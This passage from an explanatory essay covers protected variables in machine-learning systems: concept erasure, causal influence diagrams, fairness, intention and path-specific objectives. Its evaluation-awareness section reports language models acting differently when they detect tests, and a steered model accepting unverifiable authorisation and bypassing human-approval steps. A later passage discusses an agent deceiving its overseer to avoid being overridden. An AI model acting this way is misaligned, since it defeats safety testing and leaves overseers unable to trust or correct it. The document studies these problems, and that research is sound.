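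An older approach, adversarial removal, trains the network to do its task while making a classifier fail to predict X from its activations. Elazar and colleagues report that Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found this did not completely remove the information. The classifier's failure shows only that this classifier could not find X, and another one trained on the finished network might. RLACE, a later method that *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes, sets up a game between a linear predictor and a linear transformation that may remove only a limited number of dimensions. A linear predictor is easier to analyse, but defeating it gives no protection against nonlinear ones. LEACE improves on adversarial removal because its guarantee covers a whole class of predictors, though a limited one.

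The only complete protection is to make the activations independent of X, which is the aim of what *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls distributional erasure. No model trained to predict X from them, however long the training, can then do better than guessing. But this also requires removing everything correlated with X. In the example of the bank with two neighbourhoods, the only encoding of an applicant's address that is independent of group membership contains no information about the address, so the forecast returns to 11% for everyone. SPLINCE, a relative of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the activations and the outcome the designer wants to predict, but it guarantees only linear guardedness.

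Erasure is therefore most reliable when the designer fits it to a fully trained network and trains nothing afterwards. If later layers continue training and X would improve their predictions, optimization will push them to use any nonlinear trace of X that the erasure left.

### Whether a capable agent can remain ignorant

Instead of erasing X from a trained network, a designer might hope to build an agent that never learns about X. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, which limits this approach.

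The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or achieving either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

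|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices between goals. For example, we could let a recommender choose between hardening a user's opinions with an inflammatory post at most k times in a series of attempts and doing so more than k times. A competent agent will pick the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying k and finding where the choice switches, we learn roughly how often the post hardens opinions according to the estimate implied by the agent's behaviour.

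If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 50, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth, and with n at 1,000 it is within about 0.02. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model's average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

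The theorem covers what an agent knows about how the world changes, not whether it can infer a fact that it cannot see. It therefore leaves open the possibility that a capable agent is ignorant of a variable its designers want to protect. For example, an agent could know exactly how inflammatory posts affect people with mild opinions without knowing whether the current user is one of them.

The agent can also remain ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01, with δ at 0.1 and n at 50 as before, the permitted error is about 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. It also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. But Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to enough changes in its environment.

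Most importantly for recommenders, Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for myopic agents, which only have to succeed at goals that their next action can achieve. They construct an agent that is optimal at all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its policy. A system that chooses each post only to maximize the next click may still learn about opinions because they help it predict clicks, but the theorem does not imply that it must.

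Narrow or short-sighted systems can therefore be ignorant of the variable. Ignorance is unreliable for a general agent that plans over many steps, if the variable affects the goals it has to achieve. Richens and colleagues stress, however, that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. So for such an agent, the designer has to control how it uses the variable.

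### Models that can tell they are being tested

Developers test language models before release, and the results are useful only if a model would behave the same way with real users. Developers therefore want its behavior not to depend on X, which here is whether the current conversation is a test. They cannot easily hide X from the model, because an artificial scenario is itself a clue.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" in two ways. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour varies with information correlated with being evaluated. This dependence may be incidental, as when a model has overfitted to the format of test questions, or strategic, as when an agent uses that information to pursue different objectives in different settings. Other researchers look inside the model for a representation of being evaluated,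 which may or may not affect its behaviour.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied how six open models represent the difference between evaluations and real use, and what effects that representation has. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and co-authors (2025), which differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for this distinction. At its best layer, the direction separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The Olmo models, whose developer also released versions from earlier stages of training, already represented the distinction before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

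The models seldom mentioned being tested. Another model graded their answers from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for strategically adapting to the test, and gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a 0. The correlation between the probe's reading and the grade never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, the average grade rose by up to about 0.2 points in one Olmo model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. These models can evidently respond to the direction, but the added vectors were as large as typical activation vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the direction affects the models in normal use. It also measured only whether they talked about being tested, not whether they behaved better.

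Anthropic tested behaviour directly in its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model through 200 simulated scenarios while suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness, using vectors a hundredth as long as a typical list of activations. Three vectors related to being tested or watched. Five others were controls, made from pairs of sentences on unrelated topics, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

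Suppressing one vector, derived from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, made the model mention being tested significantly less often and misbehave significantly more, especially by accepting claims of authorization it could not verify and by bypassing steps that required human approval. Suppressing a second vector increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing mentions of testing, and suppressing the third had no effect distinguishable from noise. The control vectors' effects on misbehaviour were similar to the first vector's or smaller, so some of the increase may come simply from disturbing the network. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a relevant concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may do more to make the model act on concerns than to make it notice them.

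It is also hard to know what such a vector represents. Anthropic notes that one of its three vectors may also make the model more conversational and friendly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that, in one open model, amplifying features related to sycophancy (the tendency to please the user) increased evaluation awareness about as much as amplifying features related to scheming. A change in behaviour after steering could therefore come from any of several correlated concepts, a problem Elazar and colleagues tried to control for in BERT.

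Telling a model that it is being tested has larger effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of a test of their behaviour. The note reduced bias and increased mentions of testing in almost all the models. It may also have worked as a request to be careful, so X may not explain the whole effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when it appears to be under evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while adding vectors to its activations worked less well. If activation vectors are this much weaker than a sentence in the prompt, a small effect in an experiment like Anthropic's doesn't rule out a larger dependence on X.

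Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports output from a tool that translates the model's activations into text. In a simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well and did not at first mention a test, though the tool's output repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise. In other cases, the output suggested that the model took a scenario to be a fake test of whether it would refuse, but it complied with the harmful request anyway.

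The evidence is mixed on how much this matters in practice. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Among the papers that Heidari and colleagues cite, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that evaluation awareness had a limited effect, while Deckenbach and co-authors (2026) found that models with information about how evaluations are designed score as safer.

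OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers an indirect check. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised the evaluation without saying so. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness in 50.6% of its samples with Astra at maximum reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

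Developers can try to make a model's behavior depend less on whether it appears to be in a test. Heidari and colleagues report that Hua and co-authors made a model behave more as it would in deployment by changing its activations. Developers could also train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they look like a test, and reward it for acting the same way in both. Penalizing a model for mentioning tests would be a poor substitute, since it could stop mentioning them and still act differently when tested.

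An experiment in the Anthropic report on Mythos 5 suggests why training on pairs of prompts would be difficult. During training on coding tasks, the model had learned habits of presentation that earned reward, and suppressing its representation of being graded made some of them rarer. Anthropic then edited the training prompts to resemble real use. This also made the habits rarer, but the model's measured awareness of being graded fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have affected its behaviour. Pairs of prompts that differed only in the obvious signs of a test would leave those features unchanged.

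## Responding to a variable and wanting to control it

An agent that knows the protected variable might benefit from adjusting its decisions to that variable or from changing it. Whether it can do either depends on how the variable is connected to the agent's decision and objective. Everitt and colleagues proved that a designer can sometimes rule out these incentives from a diagram of the connections alone, before training the system.

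### Drawing a decision problem

One of their examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In this made-up case, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the high school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model receives each applicant's high school and gender, but not their race.

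A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with marked nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. Here the decision is the predicted grade and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding, so arrows run from school and gender to the predicted grade. Every other arrow stands for a direct effect. A chain of these arrows runs from race through school, education and actual grade to accuracy, and another arrow runs from the predicted grade to accuracy. The diagram doesn't include a policy, because the agent has yet to choose one, and it contains no numbers.

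To use the diagram, we need to know when one variable can provide information about another, given what the agent already knows. The test for this is called d-separation. In a chain such as race → school → grade, race provides information about the grade, but nothing more once we know the school. In a fork, one variable affects two others. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of physical activity, which affects both a person's fitness and the step count on their fitness tracker. The step count provides information about fitness, but no further information once we know how active the person is.

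Knowing a variable has the opposite effect when two others both affect it. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm, and normally learning about one tells us nothing about the other. But if we know that the alarm went off, learning that there was an earthquake lowers our estimate of the chance of a burglary. Two variables are d-separated if what we know blocks every path between them, and they are then independent in every model that fits the graph.

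### Knowing race and responding to race

For simplicity, we assume two races, two schools and two grades, and leave out gender and the quality of education. The two races are equally likely, the school matches race with probability 0.9, and the grade matches the school with probability 0.8. The model scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected utility is its accuracy.

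| What the model observes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| School and race | 80% |
| School only | 80% |
| Race only | 74% |
| Neither | 50% |

The figure for race alone is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, because the grade matches race when both links hold or both fail.

An observation is material if removing it lowers the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. A variable has value of information if it would be material once the agent could observe it. When the model observes the school, race has no value of information, because adding it leaves accuracy at 80%. If the university hides the school from the model, adding race raises accuracy by 24 percentage points.

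To test for value of information in a diagram, we draw an arrow from the variable to the decision. We then check whether the variable is d-separated from every utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. If it is, the variable's value doesn't change any decision's expected utility, so the agent could ignore the variable and do just as well. If it isn't, we can choose probabilities and utilities that make the variable worth knowing, as Everitt and colleagues show. We can therefore use the diagram to prove that a variable has no value of information, but not that it has some. The test doesn't apply to variables that the decision affects, since the agent can't observe the results of a decision before making it.

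A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would, in some circumstances, change the decision while the policy stays fixed. For a model that sees only an applicant's school, the only optimal policy is to predict the grade that matches the school. Changing the applicant's race could change their school, and therefore the prediction, so race has a response incentive even though it has no value of information. If the university hides the school, race has value of information but no response incentive, because the model no longer observes anything that race affects.

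To test a graph for a response incentive, we delete the arrows into the decision from observations that have no value of information, then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. We can delete these arrows because at least one optimal policy ignores all of those observations. If every path from the variable to the decision runs through them, that policy cannot respond to the variable. In the university's full diagram, for example, we delete the arrow from gender to the predicted grade because gender provides no information about grades, so gender has no response incentive.

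A designer who asks only whether the model would benefit from knowing race could wrongly conclude that race doesn't affect its predictions. In this example, race affects the predictions when the model sees the school, even though also knowing race would not improve them.

Value of information is more useful for judging why a system makes a decision. Everitt and colleagues (2019) discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other secretly wants fewer women and uses the department as a proxy for gender. Gender affects admissions through the choice of department at both universities, but only the second could have a use for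 knowing an applicant's gender. An outsider may not know what a university is trying to achieve, but the designers of a machine learning system know its training objective. Even so, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say that researchers do not yet fully understand when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another.

### Counterfactual fairness

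Response incentives are closely related to the definition of fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same, or had the same probabilities, had the person belonged to a different group. To check this, we infer what we can about the person's background from known facts, change their group in the causal model, and work out what else would have changed.

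The answer can depend on details that no data reveal. In the university example, at least two models produce exactly the same statistics, with schools matching race 90% of the time. In the first, 80% of applicants attend whichever school is typical of their race, and the other 20% attend a school that has nothing to do with race, which matches it half the time by chance. In the second, everyone's school depends on race, but 10% of applicants always attend the school typical of the other race. If an applicant attended the school typical of her race, the first model gives a chance of 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, that a different race would have changed her school, and so her predicted grade. If she attended the less typical school, that chance is zero. In the second model, the chance is 100% for every applicant.

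*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the meaning of the comparison also depends on which counterfactual worlds we choose to consider and what we think makes one of them close to ours. For example, someone who had been born a different race might also have had a different family and grown up in a different city.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected variable does not affect. Designers may need the protected variable to estimate those other variables. In one example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships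 are linear, a standard regression that includes both race and car colour is fair, because it can isolate the part of the preference for red cars that comes from aggressiveness.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a variable, such as race, if and only if that variable has a response incentive. One direction follows because an optimal policy that never responds to race is fair. For the other direction, suppose some optimal policy is fair but sometimes chooses at random. Fairness means that changing a person's race doesn't change which decisions the policy might make about them. We can list all possible decisions in a fixed order and always take the first one that the policy might make. The resulting policy is still optimal and doesn't respond to race, so race has no response incentive.

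This theorem is stronger than the observation that a system could be unfair. The university's model could be unfair with respect to race or gender, because both can affect its predictions. Some optimal policy is fair with respect to gender, but every policy that is fair with respect to race is less accurate than the best unfair one. Training the model harder for accuracy will therefore tend to make it unfair with respect to race.

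### The price of ignoring information

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the university should stop giving the model the applicant's school, which removes the response incentive on race. The definition of materiality lets us put a price on this ban:

price = best expected utility with the information − best expected utility without it

In the example, the ban costs 30 percentage points of accuracy. For every 10,000 applicants, the university gets 3,000 more predictions wrong.

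How much banning a variable lowers accuracy depends on which others are already banned. Suppose the model starts with both school and race. Banning race first doesn't lower accuracy, and then banning school lowers it by 30 points. If the university bans school first, accuracy falls by 6 points, and banning race afterwards lowers it by another 24. So an engineer who deletes the race column and finds that accuracy hasn't fallen can't conclude that race plays no part in the predictions.

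The performance lost to a ban is also the most that a system can gain by getting round it. Suppose an applicant's postcode matches their school 95% of the time and affects the grade in no other way. A model that sees the postcode can reach 77% accuracy (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), recovering 27 of the 30 percentage points lost to the ban. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may also find a way to observe a useful variable directly, as when a poker player sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. A ban that lowers performance therefore has to hold against every feature and method of inference that the designers or the training process might try.

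Changing the objective can remove the incentive to get around the ban. Suppose the university asks the model to predict only whether an applicant will get the usual grade for their school. The answer is yes for 80% of applicants from either school, so the best policy is to always predict yes. Knowing the school no longer improves the predictions, so even a more powerful model gains nothing by inferring it from the postcode. There is no response incentive on race either, even if the model still sees the school.

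One drawback of this solution is that the university no longer learns which applicants will get high grades. The designers also have to be right about the new target. If most students at one school did better than the designers thought was usual, it would again be useful to know which applicants went there.

### When an agent can gain by changing a variable

A variable has value of control if the agent could get more utility by choosing how the variable behaves. To test for this, we again delete the arrows from useless observations and look for a directed path from the variable to the utility. If there isn't one, changing the variable cannot affect the utility, because influence flows only forward along the arrows.

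Control can be valuable for two reasons. Consider a system that has to optimize its users' fitness by recommending how much they should eat. It would benefit from making them more active, because activity improves fitness. It would also benefit from better software in their fitness trackers, which would give it more accurate step counts.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that value of control includes things an agent cannot bring about. By this standard, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could have that effect. The instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues use in their 2021 paper, also requires that the agent's decision can influence the variable.

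Its definition imagines that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d such that

E[U with X as it would be under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

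We can apply this to the recommender from the two-day example by treating today's post as the decision and assuming that the recommender will show whatever suits the user tomorrow. A calm post leads to 0.5 expected clicks on each day, or 1.0 in total. The inflammatory post leads to 0.4 today and 0.7 tomorrow, because it may harden the user's opinions. Its total is 1.1, so it is the better choice.

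Now suppose the user sees the inflammatory post, but their opinions develop as if they had seen the calm one. The expected number of clicks falls to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The recommender gains 0.2 expected clicks through its effect on the user's opinions, so there is an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. For the recommender, posts must affect opinions and opinions must affect clicks. Changing the first copy of the decision would change nothing if posts didn't affect opinions, and would change opinions but not the score if opinions didn't affect clicks. The user's original opinions, from before the recommender showed them anything, affect clicks, but the recommender can't influence them, so they have value of control without an instrumental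 control incentive.

A designer can remove the incentive to control a variable by stopping the agent's decisions from affecting the variable or by stopping the variable from affecting the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues do the second by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts. The recommender may still change users' opinions as a side effect, but it isn't rewarded for doing so. Withholding users' opinions from the recommender doesn't prevent instrumental control, because the test for it does not depend on what the agent observes.

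An instrumental control incentive is not always a sign of manipulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI agent whose human overseer can override its decisions. The agent might make an override less likely by behaving well where the overseer can see it, or by deceiving the overseer. Both methods work by influencing what the overseer observes, so both meet the test for this incentive. Likewise, a recommender would have the same diagram whether it changed someone's mind with a well-argued article or a misleading headline.

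### Foreseeing an effect and intending it

Philosophers have long distinguished between effects people intend and effects they only foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be justified if the defender does not intend to kill. A modern example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die. According to the doctrine, the first pilot's act is wrong, but the second's may be permissible.

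Computer scientists have tried to define the distinction formally but have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". A common test is whether the agent would still have acted if the effect had been certain to happen anyway.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for agents that maximize expected utility. In the simplest case, an agent intends to affect a variable O by doing a if

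EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as it would be under a)

for some alternative action a′. Once the agent is sure of getting the effect on O, it no longer has a reason to prefer a.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with Louis, who plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and collect an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus and will also die. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not risk prison by planting the bomb, so he intends to kill Rufus. But he would plant it even if Sibella were sure to die anyway, so her death is a side effect. If Louis wanted both of them dead, he might plant the bomb even if one of the deaths were already certain, and the simple definition would imply that he intended neither. They therefore look for the smallest set of effects that, once guaranteed, would remove his reason to act. When Louis wants both people dead, that set contains both deaths,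 so he intends both.

By this definition, the recommender in the two-day example intends to affect its user's opinions. Suppose the user's opinions will develop as if they had seen the inflammatory post, whatever the recommender shows today. The calm post would then lead to 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 expected clicks, and the inflammatory post to 1.1. The recommender would switch to the calm post, so its reason for choosing the inflammatory one was the effect on opinions.

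Some instrumental control incentives involve no such intention. Suppose instead that users click the inflammatory post with probability 0.8, but it annoys them, which lowers their probability of clicking tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.4. Showing it is still the recommender's best choice, since it yields 1.2 expected clicks and the calm post yields 1.0. Without the annoyance it would yield 1.3, so there is an instrumental control incentive on annoyance. But the recommender does not intend to annoy anyone, because it would still choose the inflammatory post if the annoyance were guaranteed either way. It would switch to the calm post if today's clicks were guaranteed. The definition of an instrumental control incentive therefore includes effects that reduce the agent's utility, and a designer might prefer to treat those effects differently.

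In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work but find a fault in its definition of intending a particular outcome, which requires the outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible. Suppose a recommender gets its highest score when a user falls asleep with the app still playing, which the recommender cannot cause. Under the older definition, the recommender intends this outcome but not the less valuable viewing that it does cause. Ward and colleagues instead consider each set of circumstances separately. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world.

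They also prove that their definition has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. If no directed path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility, the agent cannot intentionally cause any outcome of that variable. A designer who removes every such path therefore removes both the incentive and the intention. If a path remains, the diagram is not enough to determine whether the agent intends the effect.

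Ward and colleagues suggest testing what an existing system intends by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept moving to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, which suggests that it had intended to get the coin.

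The method is less reliable with language models, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome may also have other effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. The likely explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Applied naively, however, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives.

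These tests do not require the system to model the future explicitly. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even an agent that learns by trial and error, and cannot predict the effects of its actions, can intend outcomes. Someone else then has to analyze cause and effect to distinguish its intentions from side effects. This matters for recommenders, which could learn that a sequence of posts brings clicks without representing the change in opinion that leads to those clicks.

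Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on how finely we divide events into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the person's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Similarly, a recommender might intend to harden a user's opinions but not to cause the family quarrels that follow, even if the quarrels are certain. A designer who wants to protect users' families therefore can't rely on a test for intention.

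Ward and colleagues say that their definition matches the legal concept of direct intent, while the broader concept of indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect excuse an unintended harm only if the good effect is important enough to justify it and people try to keep the harm as small as possible.

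### The limits of the diagrams

All these tests assume the diagram is correct. If the designers leave out the arrow from posts to opinions, they will find no instrumental control incentive on opinions, whatever the recommender does in practice. Everitt and colleagues think this problem is less serious for artificial agents than for causal models in general, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices of inputs and objective. But the effect of posts on opinions doesn't follow from those choices, so researchers have to measure it.

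The tests also do not measure how strong an incentive is, so we need the numbers as well as the diagram to predict what the recommender will do. Suppose the inflammatory post in the original two-day example hardens opinions with probability only 0.1. It then leads to 0.94 expected clicks, compared with 1.0 for the calm post, so the recommender does better with the calm post. But if the user saw the calm post while their opinions developed as if they had seen the inflammatory one, the expected number of clicks would be 1.04. The instrumental control incentive is therefore still present, even though the best policy never hardens anyone's opinions.

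The theorems concern optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. A poorly trained model might respond to gender even though this doesn't improve its performance, or fail to learn that changing opinions would. As training improves, the analysis should predict a system's behavior more accurately. But the absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. If several policies are optimal, training may still produce one that responds to it.

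Finally, the theorems cover a single decision, while a recommender makes many. We can treat its whole policy as one decision, but then we can't tell which post an incentive applies to. Or we can study the choice of one post and hold the rule for choosing the others fixed, as in the two-day example, although in practice that rule might change too.

The working group's article describes a case where this second approach fails. In a common training method, one part of a system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's objective is a high score from the critic, so no path runs from its action through the state of the world to its utility, and the test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the reward that follows each action, and that reward depends on the state. As the critic improves, the actor comes to behave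 as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward.

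## Objectives that ignore effects through a chosen variable

A recommender can model its user's opinions and predict how each post would change them, yet have no incentive to change them. To achieve this, its designers have to score each post as if it had no effect on opinions. This leaves that effect out of the objective without making the world model less accurate.

### Freezing the user's preferences

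Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward predicted clicks instead of real ones works this way. The designers freeze the preference model that makes the predictions, meaning they stop updating it after training.

Suppose an app suggests five links one after another, and a user who doesn't click a link leaves. The user clicks a link about cats with probability 0.5 and a link about pandas with probability 0.4. But anyone who clicks one panda link becomes so fond of pandas that they click every panda link after it. The expected numbers of clicks are

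five cat links: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

five panda links: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

five panda links, with taste fixed: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

A recommender that maximizes real clicks shows pandas. If it instead maximizes clicks under the frozen model, which holds the user's taste fixed, it shows cats, even if it can predict exactly how pandas would affect the user. This loses the platform about half its clicks. A more powerful search would still choose cats, because no mixture of cat and panda links beats five cat links when taste is fixed.

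For this to work, Everitt and colleagues stress, designers must train the model to predict what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts. A model fitted to ordinary logs will include that effect. An average panda session contains 2.6 links and 2 clicks, so the model would learn that users click 77% of panda links, and the recommender would go back to showing pandas.

As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually. In the example, this means using only the first link of each session, which gives the correct figure of 40% but discards more than 60% of the panda data. The remedy also doesn't help much with a user who joined years ago, because the platform has already influenced the tastes that the model would hold fixed.

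### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. It applies the method to "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank the possibilities, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. They may be unable to enforce the reward, since an agent that can rewrite its reward function can also delete the penalty for doing so. The reward may be illegal, for example if it encourages a trading system to move a market price. Or an institution may want to keep roles separate, as when it asks judges to apply the law whatever the political consequences.

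Let Z be the delicate state, a the action that the designers want to score, and ā a default action. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. To leave out the paths through Z, the designers use

score(a) = E[U under a, with Z as it would be under ā]

This is a nested counterfactual because it places one hypothetical (what Z would have been under ā) inside another (what would happen under a). In the two-day example, with the calm post as the default, the inflammatory post scores 0.9 and the calm post scores 1.0, so the recommender shows the calm post.

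The choice of default can change the result. Suppose the recommender must choose either two calm posts or two inflammatory ones, and a user with hardened opinions clicks calm posts with probability 0.1. The scores are as follows.

| | Default: calm post | Default: inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|
| Two calm posts | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Two inflammatory posts | 0.8 | 1.05 |

With the inflammatory default, the recommender chooses inflammatory posts, which harden opinions. It has no incentive to harden them, because every choice is scored as if opinions were those an inflammatory post would produce. But inflammatory posts score highest given those opinions, so the recommender shows them anyway.

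Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what Z would have done by default. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which the designers choose a policy they trust and simulate how Z would develop under it. If they can't simulate the whole system but know how Z usually changes, they can use a state baseline, a rule that predicts the next value of Z from the present state. The simplest is to assume that Z keeps its present value, which works if Z changes little. The frozen preference model is an example of this.

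The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the agent could raise its score by influencing the estimate. When this condition holds, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z, but it can still observe Z and respond to it. A path-specific objective therefore suits the recommender's designers but not the bank.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

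A platform generally cannot estimate these scores by assigning posts to users at random if the effects take more than one time step. Farquhar and colleagues base this on a theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl published in 2005. The problem arises when the action affects a variable W, and W affects the utility through both a path the designers keep and one they cut. The score then requires W to have its value under a on one path and its value under ā on the other, for the same person at the same time.

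Suppose a platform can show each user video A or video B, and half the users finish whichever one they see. Everyone who finishes a video changes their opinion, and nobody else does. Users share a video only if they have finished it and changed their opinion. The platform treats opinions as delicate, takes A as the default, and wants to maximize shares.

To score B, the designers need to know how many of the users who would finish B would also have finished A. If the same users would finish either video, B scores 0.5, as A does. If the users who would finish B are exactly those who would not finish A, B scores 0. In both cases, a randomized trial would find that half the users finish each video. Even an experiment that controlled who finishes and what they think could not distinguish the two cases, because it would never observe the same user under both videos at once.

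A simulator can make the comparison by running the same user twice with the same random events. Outside a simulator, the designers need further assumptions, and weaker assumptions may give only a range. In this example the range is 0 to 0.5, which is too wide to be very useful. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. The recommender may then choose worse videos, but the objective doesn't reward it for changing opinions.

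### Barging and recommending

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long path, take the short path, or barge into the person.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
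| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

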